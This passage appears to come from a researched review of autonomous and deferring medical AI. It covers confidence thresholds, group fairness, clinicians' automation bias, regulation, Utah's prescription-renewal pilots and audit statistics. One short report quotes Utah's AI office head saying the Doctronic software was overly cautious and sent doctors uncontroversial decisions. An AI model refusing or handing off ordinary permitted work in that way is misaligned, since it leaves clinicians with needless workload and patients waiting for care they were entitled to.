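Some patients have a disease that is not on the software's list. A score can be a good measure of whether the leading diagnosis beats the others but a poor measure of whether any of them fits. For instance, the gap between the two best scores can be just as wide when both diagnoses fit the patient poorly.

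Jiang and colleagues found this trade-off in tests outside rare disease. In one, a program searched for research abstracts relevant to a scientific claim. The gap between the two highest scores was a better predictor than the top score of whether the top-ranked abstract was right. But when the researchers removed some relevant abstracts from the collection, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that no right answer remained. A diagnostic system would need one check for whether its top answer is right and another for whether the right answer is among its options at all.

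Detectors for unfamiliar cases are meant to answer the second question, but they can perform very badly. Shakir and colleagues gave one version of their skin model 362 images of conditions outside its four categories. They measured how well three scores separated these images from familiar ones:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.52 |
| Energy score | 0.60 |

The first two performed close to chance. Even with the energy score, a threshold that caught 95% of the unlisted conditions would also have flagged about 97% of the familiar lesions, leaving almost none for the system to diagnose alone. The images of unlisted conditions were also ordinary clinical photographs from another hospital, which should have made them easier to recognise as unfamiliar. Shakir and colleagues did not test detectors that measure distance from the training data, which might have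 done better.

Scope rules are more dependable when staff can check them without making a diagnosis. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* evaluates Lunit INSIGHT CXR in children. This commercial program was developed with 262,445 X-rays of adults and gives each of ten findings a score from 0 to 100. An age limit would keep children out of the autonomous stream, with almost no drawback except that the program would cover fewer patients. But an age limit does not help an adult with a broken rib, because fractures are not among the ten findings. Low scores for all ten show only that the program found none of them, so a hospital could not treat them as a normal report.

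### One threshold and unequal groups

A single threshold can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups of patients. Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin *m*, which equals the confidence when an answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at 0 for a completely uncertain answer. At a threshold *τ*, accuracy among the accepted answers is

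P(*m* ≥ *τ*) / [P(*m* ≥ *τ*) + P(*m* ≤ −*τ*)].

Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy with no deferral | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

The threshold helps the first group most. The second also improves, but falls further behind the first. The third gets less accurate, because most of the system's confident answers for that group are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

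They found both patterns in their 2020 experiments on photographs, text and X-rays. On pairs of sentences, when the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that deferring uncertain cases improved income predictions overall, but the rate of false negatives differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), one cause is that uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data.

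There is less direct medical evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* notes that few researchers have applied deferral to medical images, and *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) says that the usual fairness tests in medical imaging ignore deferral. Most medical studies therefore measure only whether the same threshold or score works equally well for everyone.

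The largest of these, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals, with one threshold per model for all patients. At one hospital, false-alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, they differed in 54 models, typically by 6 per 100.

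The models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones did not differ significantly by race in either hospital, although the statistical tests could have missed a moderate difference. The problem therefore seems to come mainly from where the threshold falls within each group's scores. When software clears patients, a false alarm sends a healthy person to a clinician, so a group with few false alarms has more of its patients cleared without one. That group also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so the software would wrongly clear a larger share of its sick patients, although the differences in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital.

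Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test a correction. Separate thresholds take little computation, but they require data on each patient's group, and small groups may have too few cases to set a threshold reliably.

Hospitals also have to decide which measure to equalise across groups. Suppose 1% of one group and 5% of another have a disease, and the software clears 60% of healthy patients and 4% of sick ones in both. The miss rate among sick patients is equal, but the chance that a cleared patient has the disease is 0.07% in the first group and 0.35% in the second. Equalising that chance would require a stricter threshold for clearing patients in the second group, so its healthy members would see a clinician more often. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* explains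 that if base rates differ between groups, a risk score cannot both mean the same thing and have the same error rates in every group.

Recalibrating each group's scores separately can help when one group's scores are too high or too low. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. Its predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and by 3.0 points for those of other or unknown race, and the researchers flagged both groups for recalibration before use. The model was also worst at ranking patients aged 80 or over by risk, and this group died most often. Recalibration would do little to improve that ranking. Age was also a weak point for language-model agents.

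Overall accuracy within a group can mislead as well. In Shakir and colleagues' smartphone test, accuracy was highest for patients under 40, at 78%. But 159 of their 209 images showed ordinary moles and only two showed melanomas. When each lesion type counted equally, accuracy for these patients was 36%, the lowest of the three age groups. The researchers could not check results by skin tone because the data had no usable record of it.

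Some groups of patients never get a confident answer. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the disease-profile program flagged its answer as reliable for 24.6% of patients with more than 15 recorded findings, but for none of the 217 patients with one or two. Its first diagnosis was right for 19.4% of them, not much below the 24.0% for patients with 8 to 11 findings. The score partly measured how thoroughly doctors had described the patient, which puts people at a first appointment at a disadvantage. Removing this dependence would have lowered accuracy among answers flagged as reliable from 81% to about 71%.

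Better training could in principle reduce these gaps at their source. However, *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* cites a comparison of ten methods on nine medical datasets in which none significantly outperformed ordinary training.

### Errors that no confidence score can reveal

No score can reveal a tumour that leaves no trace on the image. Detecting it requires another source of information, such as the endoscopy report in the colon biopsy workflow.

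Disease can also be visible without affecting the score. In Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' test, the models found between 3% and 46% of the smallest brain lesions. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average stated confidence was almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.95. That confidence would give a clinician almost no warning when a miss was most likely. Language-model agents that repeat the same wrong diagnosis on every run give no warning either.

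A hospital can't find these errors from the scores alone. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a choice between two confidence signals, the top score and the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose the two signals are independent and have the same distribution at two hospitals, and the software is right half the time at each. At the first hospital, it is right whenever the gap is above its median. At the second, it is right whenever the top score is above its median. If both hospitals accept the software's answers for the half of cases with the largest gaps, every accepted answer is right at the first hospital but only half are right at the second. Because the scores look the same at both, the hospitals need confirmed diagnoses to discover the difference.

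## What clinicians do with the cases handed to them

A clinician looks at a case that the system defers, but not at one it gets confidently wrong. Most simulations of deferral take the clinicians' answers from old records, and so assume that people treat a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption and found that it does not fully hold.

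### An experiment on acute respiratory failure

Acute respiratory failure often comes from pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, a chronic lung disease. Some patients have two or all three of these, and others have none. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each of them nine written cases from a set of 45 real patients:

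1. The clinician read three cases with no AI, rated how likely each disease was and chose treatments.
2. The researchers introduced an AI model that scores each disease from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that sometimes abstains.
3. Six more cases followed, three of them with at least one disease that the model usually got wrong. The first group saw the misleading score. The second saw the message "the model defers to you" in its place, next to the scores for the other diseases.

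Clinicians in the second group could not continue until they had confirmed that a deferral says nothing about whether the patient has the disease.

The main results cover 28 predictions, for 23 patients, that the model got mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, as a share of decisions where the disease was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
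| Missed treatment, as a share of decisions where the disease was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to make both kinds of error, as automation bias would predict. Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

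If a patient has the disease, a wrong score is a low one. This means that clinicians who saw a deferral missed treatments about as often as those who saw a score suggesting the disease was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the check on their understanding. Or they may have given more weight to the diseases whose scores were displayed, because those came to mind more easily.

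Both explanations imply that clinicians' rate of unnecessary treatment should also have fallen below its level without AI, but it stayed at about 40%. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 19% to 68%), so a real fall could have gone unnoticed.

The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could also explain part of the difference from the baseline. Case order does not affect the comparison between the two AI groups, which had almost the same rates of missed treatment. The study therefore gives good evidence that hiding wrong scores did not prevent missed treatments, and somewhat weaker evidence that abstention caused them.

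Previous experience with decision support tools may matter. Missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher under abstention than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Profession is unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatment rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

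Unlike clinicians in a working hospital, those in the experiment answered an online survey, with no real patient at risk and little training in the tool. The AI also abstained on one disease while still scoring others, whereas ChestLink hands over the whole X-ray. If the visible scores distracted clinicians from the disease whose score was hidden, a system that withholds all its scores would not have this effect.

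The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and they hid a few correct scores to imitate an imperfect system. A system using a real confidence score would hide many more correct predictions and leave some wrong ones visible. The results therefore show how clinicians respond when a system abstains, not how well a complete system would perform.

Even a modest effect could cancel much of the benefit of deferral. In the invented CoDoC example, if clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases fell by seven percentage points, as it did in this experiment, about 17 of the 23 extra right answers would be lost.

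### Whether to show the AI's guess

A hospital can send a deferred case with no comment, with a note that the AI deferred, or with the AI's best guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared these options using wildlife photographs. They asked 198 people online whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80, but participants learned this for only half of them. The percentages are the share of right answers, and those in the last column follow from the published averages:

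| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

In Bondi and colleagues' study, a deferral note improved people's judgement. They suggest that participants expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also rated cases as harder when the AI abstained, but they still missed more treatments. An important difference is that Bondi's participants gave a single yes-or-no answer for each photograph, while the clinicians had to consider three diseases with only some of the scores missing.

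Showing the guess lowered accuracy because wrong guesses did more harm than right ones did good. Without a deferral note, a right guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If *a* is the share of guesses that are right, showing them helps only when

5.1*a* > 8.7(1 − *a*), so *a* > 63%.

The model was right about only 58% of the photographs it deferred. That figure will not carry over to medicine, but a diagnostic system also defers the cases in which its guess is least reliable, so automation bias is more dangerous in deferred cases than across all cases.

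Junior doctors may be at particular risk. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Some estimates were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of cases in which residents recommended the right next step:

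| | Right AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, the junior residents' figure fell from 92% to 48%, or from 23 of 25 answers to 12 of 25.

Suppose a system shows its guess on deferred cases and is right on about 60% of them. At the rates in the table, junior residents would choose the right next step in 64.5% of cases, compared with about 76% if the guesses were right 95% of the time. Senior residents would be right about 90% of the time at either accuracy. The study did not test residents without an AI estimate, so it cannot show whether hiding the guess would have been better. The wrong estimates were typically off by 41 percentage points, and senior residents may find smaller errors harder to reject.

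Training clinicians in AI literacy may not prevent errors caused by faulty AI output. Tang and Chen cite work by Qazi and others in which biased or overconfident output reduced clinicians' accuracy even after such training.

### Guidance after a first answer

The timing of the AI's output can also vary. Jia and colleagues distinguish a concurrent workflow, in which the clinician sees the output from the start, from a sequential one, in which the clinician first reviews the case alone. PRAIM's safety net was sequential, because it appeared only after a radiologist had judged a suspicious mammogram normal.

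Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used the same order in what they call guided deferral. Their language model reads reports of spinal MRI scans and estimates the probability *p* that a particular part of the spine has narrowed. Its confidence is

2 × |*p* − 0.5|,

which is 0 at *p* = 0.5 and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. When confidence is low, the model passes the report to a person, along with a probability, the best reason to think that the disorder is present and the best reason to think that it is absent.

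Strong and colleagues tested this on 20 biomedical researchers who were not specialists in spinal disease. Each read the 30 reports the model was least certain about and answered before seeing any guidance. When an answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the guidance and could change the answer; otherwise, the participant moved on. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply adopting its answers.

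This is encouraging, but the pilot cannot show that the written reasons made the difference. Because the question was yes-or-no, participants who learned that the model disagreed also learned its answer, and a second look might have helped by itself. A comparison group told only that the model disagreed would have isolated the effect of the reasons. The guidance also never appeared when a participant and the model made the same mistake. Participants worked from written reports, outside their own field, so specialists reading scans might gain less.

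The probability in the guidance could mislead clinicians. The model writes it as part of its text, and on test data these written probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.27. A separate classifier that read the model's internal state had an error of 0.01. That error was low partly because about 95% of the answers were negative, but the classifier still did better, by 0.08 to 0.23, on a measure that Strong and colleagues designed for such unbalanced data. A hospital that shows clinicians a probability should therefore take it from the classifier.

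### What prescribers want to see

LaRocco and colleagues asked the 136 prescribers in their survey what a drug-prescribing system should display when it hands over a case. The survey described two situations in which the system had low confidence. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the training data contained few patients similar to the one being treated. These correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although the survey did not use those terms.

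| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar type of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Respondents' preferences clearly shifted between the two scenarios, but even for the unfamiliar patient, fewer than half wanted the system to withhold its suggestions. Some wrote that they wanted both the options and the data. About 60% thought the two situations needed fundamentally different approaches to review, while 23% would handle them the same way.

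Prescribers also distrusted handovers based on poorly calibrated confidence. They rated safety on a scale where 3 meant as safe as a system that never hands over a case. A system with calibrated confidence averaged 3.7, and one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.1. They evidently thought an unreliable confidence check was worse than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. Support for autonomy was low in any case. Only 23.5% supported unsupervised refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and no more than about 5% supported unsupervised new prescriptions.

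These are opinions about imagined situations, mostly from one university hospital system, and people do not always decide better with the display they prefer. For unfamiliar patients, the most popular choice resembles the abstention that went with more missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A possible remedy is to tell clinicians why the system abstained. "The model has seen few patients like this and has not assessed pneumonia" is harder to mistake for a negative result than "the model defers to you". Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Bondi and colleagues tested such a message.

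For ambiguous cases, it seems reasonable for the system to show a list of options, preferably after the clinician has recorded a first answer. The best choice may also depend on the finding. In Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray data, AI help improved radiologists' accuracy for some findings but not others, and the gains were largest for fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and fractures.

### Advice on the other cases

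When an AI abstains on some cases, people may treat its advice on others differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with AI advice. The AI withheld its advice from one group on two of the first six decisions, and gave everyone advice on the last two.

People who considered themselves experts accepted that later advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained, and 38.2% of the time if it had always advised. The others accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes abstained (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. But in place of the abstentions, the AI twice recommended that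 people in the comparison group choose a different option, even if their own choice was already good, which may have irritated the experts.

Doctors who ignore good advice might benefit from the same effect. But all the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. In a clinic, doctors who accepted more advice would also follow more of the software's mistakes.

### Time saved on the remaining work

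Clearing 40% of cases saves 40% of the work only if every case takes equally long. Software clears the plainest cases, which are probably the quickest to read. If it clears a share *c* of the cases, and each remaining case takes *r* times as long as a cleared one, the share of reading time saved is

*c*/(*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*).

With *c* = 40%, the saving is 25% if the remaining cases take twice as long as those the system handles alone, 18% if three times as long, and 12% if five times as long.

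Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut the work on a month's photographs from 302 hours to about 3, but their other figures suggest a much smaller saving. The 302 hours are based on ten seconds for each of 109,000 images, but elsewhere they put the time for an easy image at one second. If only the roughly 1,000 images that the system defers take ten seconds each, reading everything would take about 33 hours, and the system would save about 30 hours instead of 299.

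These reading times are guesses. Jia and colleagues also argue that delegation could save clinicians time, but they did not measure the saving. The reductions of 44% in MASAI and 63.6% in AITIC are in the number of readings, not in the hours spent reading. To plan its staffing, a hospital could run a silent trial and time radiologists on the cases the software would have cleared.

Using AI output also takes time. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and others in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's results because reconciling them with their own was so demanding.

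### A review stream with more disease

When a diagnostic system takes out normal cases, disease is more common among the cases left for clinicians. In AITIC, about 8 of every 1,000 women had a cancer that at least one strategy found. Among the women whose images radiologists read under the AI strategy, the figure was 21 per 1,000.

How readers respond is less certain. Suppose a faint mark is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If a woman's risk was 8 per 1,000 before the mark was seen, the mark raises her probability of cancer to about 14%. If her risk was 21 per 1,000, the mark raises it to about 30%. A reader who knows that the pile contains more cancer might therefore recall more women. But the software may have kept the image in the pile because of the same mark. The reader would then be counting the same evidence twice, and 30% would be too high.

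Seeing disease more often could also keep readers alert and help them miss less of it. Recalls rose in AITIC, but the radiologists could also see the software's assessment, so it is unclear from the trial whether the case mix had any effect. Researchers could test this by placing the same images in two piles, one with the usual share of normal cases and one with fewer, and showing readers no AI output with either.

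Clinicians also need to know what a deferral means in the system they use. A deferral from ChestLink means only that the system could not rule out disease. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 540 of the 637 deferred cases were healthy. A radiologist who treated every deferral as a warning would order many needless tests. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have made the opposite mistake.

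### Fewer normal cases for trainees

Trainees learn what normal looks like by seeing many normal images. Under AITIC's AI strategy, radiologists would never see the images of about 64% of the healthy women, and those images would mostly be the most clearly normal ones. Trainees might then find it harder to recognise harmless variation, or to challenge the software when it is wrong.

This is an argument rather than a measured effect. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that residents with more training resisted wrong AI estimates far better, but those residents had both practiced longer and completed a rotation in breast imaging. The study cannot show which of these helped, or how many normal cases a trainee needs.

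A hospital could protect its trainees by having them read a random sample of the cases the software cleared, without seeing its result. A senior radiologist would need to check their answers, which would use up some of the time saved, but the readings would also help find errors the software made when acting alone.

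## Approval, monitoring and responsibility

Before diagnostic software has assessed most of its patients, a regulator decides whether it may close cases alone. Afterwards, the manufacturer and the hospital have to notice if it starts to fail on cases that no clinician reads.

### What regulators permit

Several diagnostic devices have permission for autonomous use, each for a narrow task, although some research papers wrongly state that no regulator has approved one. The FDA authorised autonomous use of AutoPap for cervical slides in 1998 and of IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease in 2018. In Europe, ChestLink, DERM and Vara's mammography software are certified for autonomous use.

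The FDA sorts imaging software by whether it is intended to prioritise cases, assist a reader or decide alone. IDx-DR, which decides alone, is in class II (moderate risk), as are most triage programs, so the risk class doesn't identify a product's intended use. Manufacturers usually test assisting software by measuring how well clinicians perform with it, whereas the manufacturer of IDx-DR had to show the sensitivity and specificity of the software itself.

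European law classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the software is normally in class IIa, but it moves to IIb if an error could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in class IIb and DERM in class III. An independent body must assess products in all three classes. The intended purpose on the certificate determines whether the software may act alone.

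The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Oversight means that people must be able to monitor the system and stop it, but the Act doesn't require a person to read every case. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed leaving most of them to medical-device law.

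Britain accepts European certification for many devices, but certification alone does not determine how the NHS may use them. NICE's recommendation of DERM, for example, is conditional on more evidence. For X-rays, the UK regulations on medical radiation also require a clinical evaluation of every exposure, and the usual interpretation is that a trained person has to be responsible for it. This rule does not apply to DERM, which works from photographs.

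### Widening authority in stages

Approval rests on tests at other sites, so a hospital still has to find out how the software performs on its own patients. It can widen the software's authority in four stages:

1. **Silent trial.** Clinicians' answers are independent of the software, and the hospital can count how many cases it would have closed and how often it would have contradicted them.
2. **A clinician checks every case.** The software drafts the result and a clinician approves it before it goes out. This tests the whole workflow, but clinicians who have seen the draft may follow it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement in a silent trial.
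3. **A clinician checks a sample.** Most results go out unread. A patient with a wrong result now depends on somebody finding the error later.
4. **Autonomy.** The software closes cases as routine, and the hospital relies on occasional audits, later diagnoses and automatic alarms.

Many schemes add a step between the second and third stages, in which a clinician checks every case soon after the result is sent. Errors can still reach patients, but the check limits how long they go uncorrected.

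### Utah's prescription pilots

The best-documented public attempt at staged autonomy concerns prescriptions, not diagnosis. Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that temporarily waives laws so that companies can test AI under supervision. In January 2026 a chatbot from the company Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions there. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October despite its title. A request goes as follows:

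1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician takes the case.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
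4. The software applies clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

Fixed rules limit the software to renewing about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. It must hand over cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or exceed a preset level of complexity. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement does not specify how the software measures complexity or what the threshold is, so an outsider cannot check whether the measure is calibrated.

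In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for acne treatment, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne software, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because it issues first prescriptions. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the patient scans their face with a phone and answers health questions, and the software scores the acne's severity and picks one of eight skin treatments. A news summary reposted in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (2026) adds that the software must pass the case to a doctor if it cannot "confidently select a treatment".

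Both pilots loosen supervision after a set number of cases:

| Supervision | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| Doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctor checks a sample each month | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

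These samples are too small to rule out rare harm. If doctors found no serious error in the first 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 0.24% after 1,250. For acne, the limits are 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. The smaller samples are easier to defend for acne because the eight drugs' side effects are limited to skin irritation or dryness, according to Nolla Health's chief executive, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners.

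The renewal agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase. A numerical threshold set in advance would have made the decision to move on easier to check.

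### Results and objections

In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The software passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to TechTarget. Agreement rose from 91% to 97% after a second review, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would dispute about 65 of them at first and 22 after the second review. Under monthly sampling, auditors would see only one or two of those 22.

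The 97% figure probably overstates how well the software performs. According to the state, the further review covered cases in which the software and the doctor disagreed. Such a review can turn disagreement into agreement, but it can't uncover a renewal that both wrongly approved. In addition, the first reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Yesil adds that agreement between the software and doctors does not prove that patients avoid harm from their drugs over time.

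Other early signs are mildly reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It also says the state lacks robust evidence of benefits. State of Utah slides report that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told the Associated Press that the software had been overly cautious and often sent doctors uncontroversial decisions (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

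Utah had little evidence on renewals before the launch, though a silent trial could have supplied it. Doctronic's proposal cited 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' 99.2% of the time, but those patients had new complaints. When doctors reviewed actual renewals, first-round agreement was eight percentage points lower. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills first.

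In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected in a letter that the board had heard of the pilot only after the launch, and argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand.

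Doctors elsewhere raised similar concerns. The American College of Physicians urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Fortune (2026) reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued that even a small error rate can do real harm when a system is widely used. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the software cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug that lowers it. A confidence score cannot make up for that missing measurement, just as it cannot for the missing temperatures in the intensive care records.

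The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responds to the point about missing information by arguing that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue, telehealth companies treat people whose records they cannot see, and Utah's pharmacists may issue a 30-day emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. But the memorandum concedes that up-to-date records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

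It considered three options: require access to the patient's health record or a free video appointment, encourage one or the other and record why patients decline, or change nothing. It recommended the second, partly because a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of Utah's adults, and partly because a doctor already reviews every renewal in Phase One. This last reason is weak, because the doctor's review ends when the software starts to act alone.

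The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and anyone who answered "yes" to any of them would be referred to a doctor. All patients on these blood thinners would also need a doctor's visit after about 90 days, then a doctor's review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. These are sensible limits on scope, but they are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's statement that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

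### Auditing cases that nobody else reads

Once the software acts alone, a patient whose scan it wrongly clears may return a year later, go to another hospital or never learn of the mistake. Hospitals therefore audit some cleared cases, as Utah plans to do with renewals.

Small audits are poor at detecting a gradual decline. Suppose software clears 50,000 cases a year, 0.1% of them wrongly, and clinicians reread a random 5%. They read 2,500 cases and expect to find 2.5 errors, while another 47.5 go unseen. If the error rate doubles, they expect 5. The number actually found varies by chance, so the two situations overlap:

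| Errors found in a year | Chance if the rate is 0.1% | Chance if it has doubled to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 54% | 12% |
| 3 to 5 | 41% | 49% |
| 6 or more | 4% | 38% |

A hospital that raises the alarm at six errors will have a false alarm about once in 24 years, but will miss a doubled error rate in most years. Clinicians would have to reread 10,000 cases, a fifth of everything the software cleared, to detect a doubling 84% of the time with a similar risk of false alarms. The small audit is much better at detecting large increases. If the error rate rose tenfold, auditors would expect to find 25 errors instead of 2.5.

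These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error. If they spot only 80%, the expected counts fall to 2 and 4. They will also question many correct decisions, as DERM's second readers did when they overturned more than a third of its discharges, so someone has to decide which of the disputed decisions were wrong. Auditors who know that the software cleared every image may read less carefully. Mixing in some known abnormal scans would help keep them alert and show how many they miss.

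Audits can find more errors for the same effort if they concentrate on cases near the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 least confident of the cleared cases contain 40 of the 50 errors. The hospital could reread 2,000 of those and 500 of the other 40,000. It would then expect to find about 8 errors instead of 2.5, and its chance of detecting a doubled error rate within a year would rise from 38% to about 75%.

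To estimate the total number of errors from a weighted audit, the hospital divides the errors found in each group by the share of that group it reread:

total errors ≈ (errors found near the threshold)/0.20 + (errors found elsewhere)/0.0125.

An error found far from the threshold therefore counts as 80 errors, which makes the estimate unstable. Weighting also assumes that new errors will arise where the old ones did. If a new scanner caused 50 extra mistakes, all among the most confident cases, the weighted audit would find 0.6 of them on average and a simple random audit would find 2.5. A hospital worried about confident errors should keep a substantial random sample in its audit.

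### Later diagnoses, alarms and withdrawal

Linking cleared cases to later diagnoses covers every patient, not just a sample. Breast screening programmes already do this when they count interval cancers. If 60% of the 50 errors led to a recorded diagnosis within a year, the hospital would find 30. If the error rate doubled, it would find 60, a difference it could easily detect. But some cleared patients also develop the disease after the scan. With 100 such patients, the totals would be 130 and 160, and the hospital would detect the change about 80% of the time, provided it knew the usual total well. The drawback is that by the time the figures arrive, the software has cleared at least another 50,000 people.

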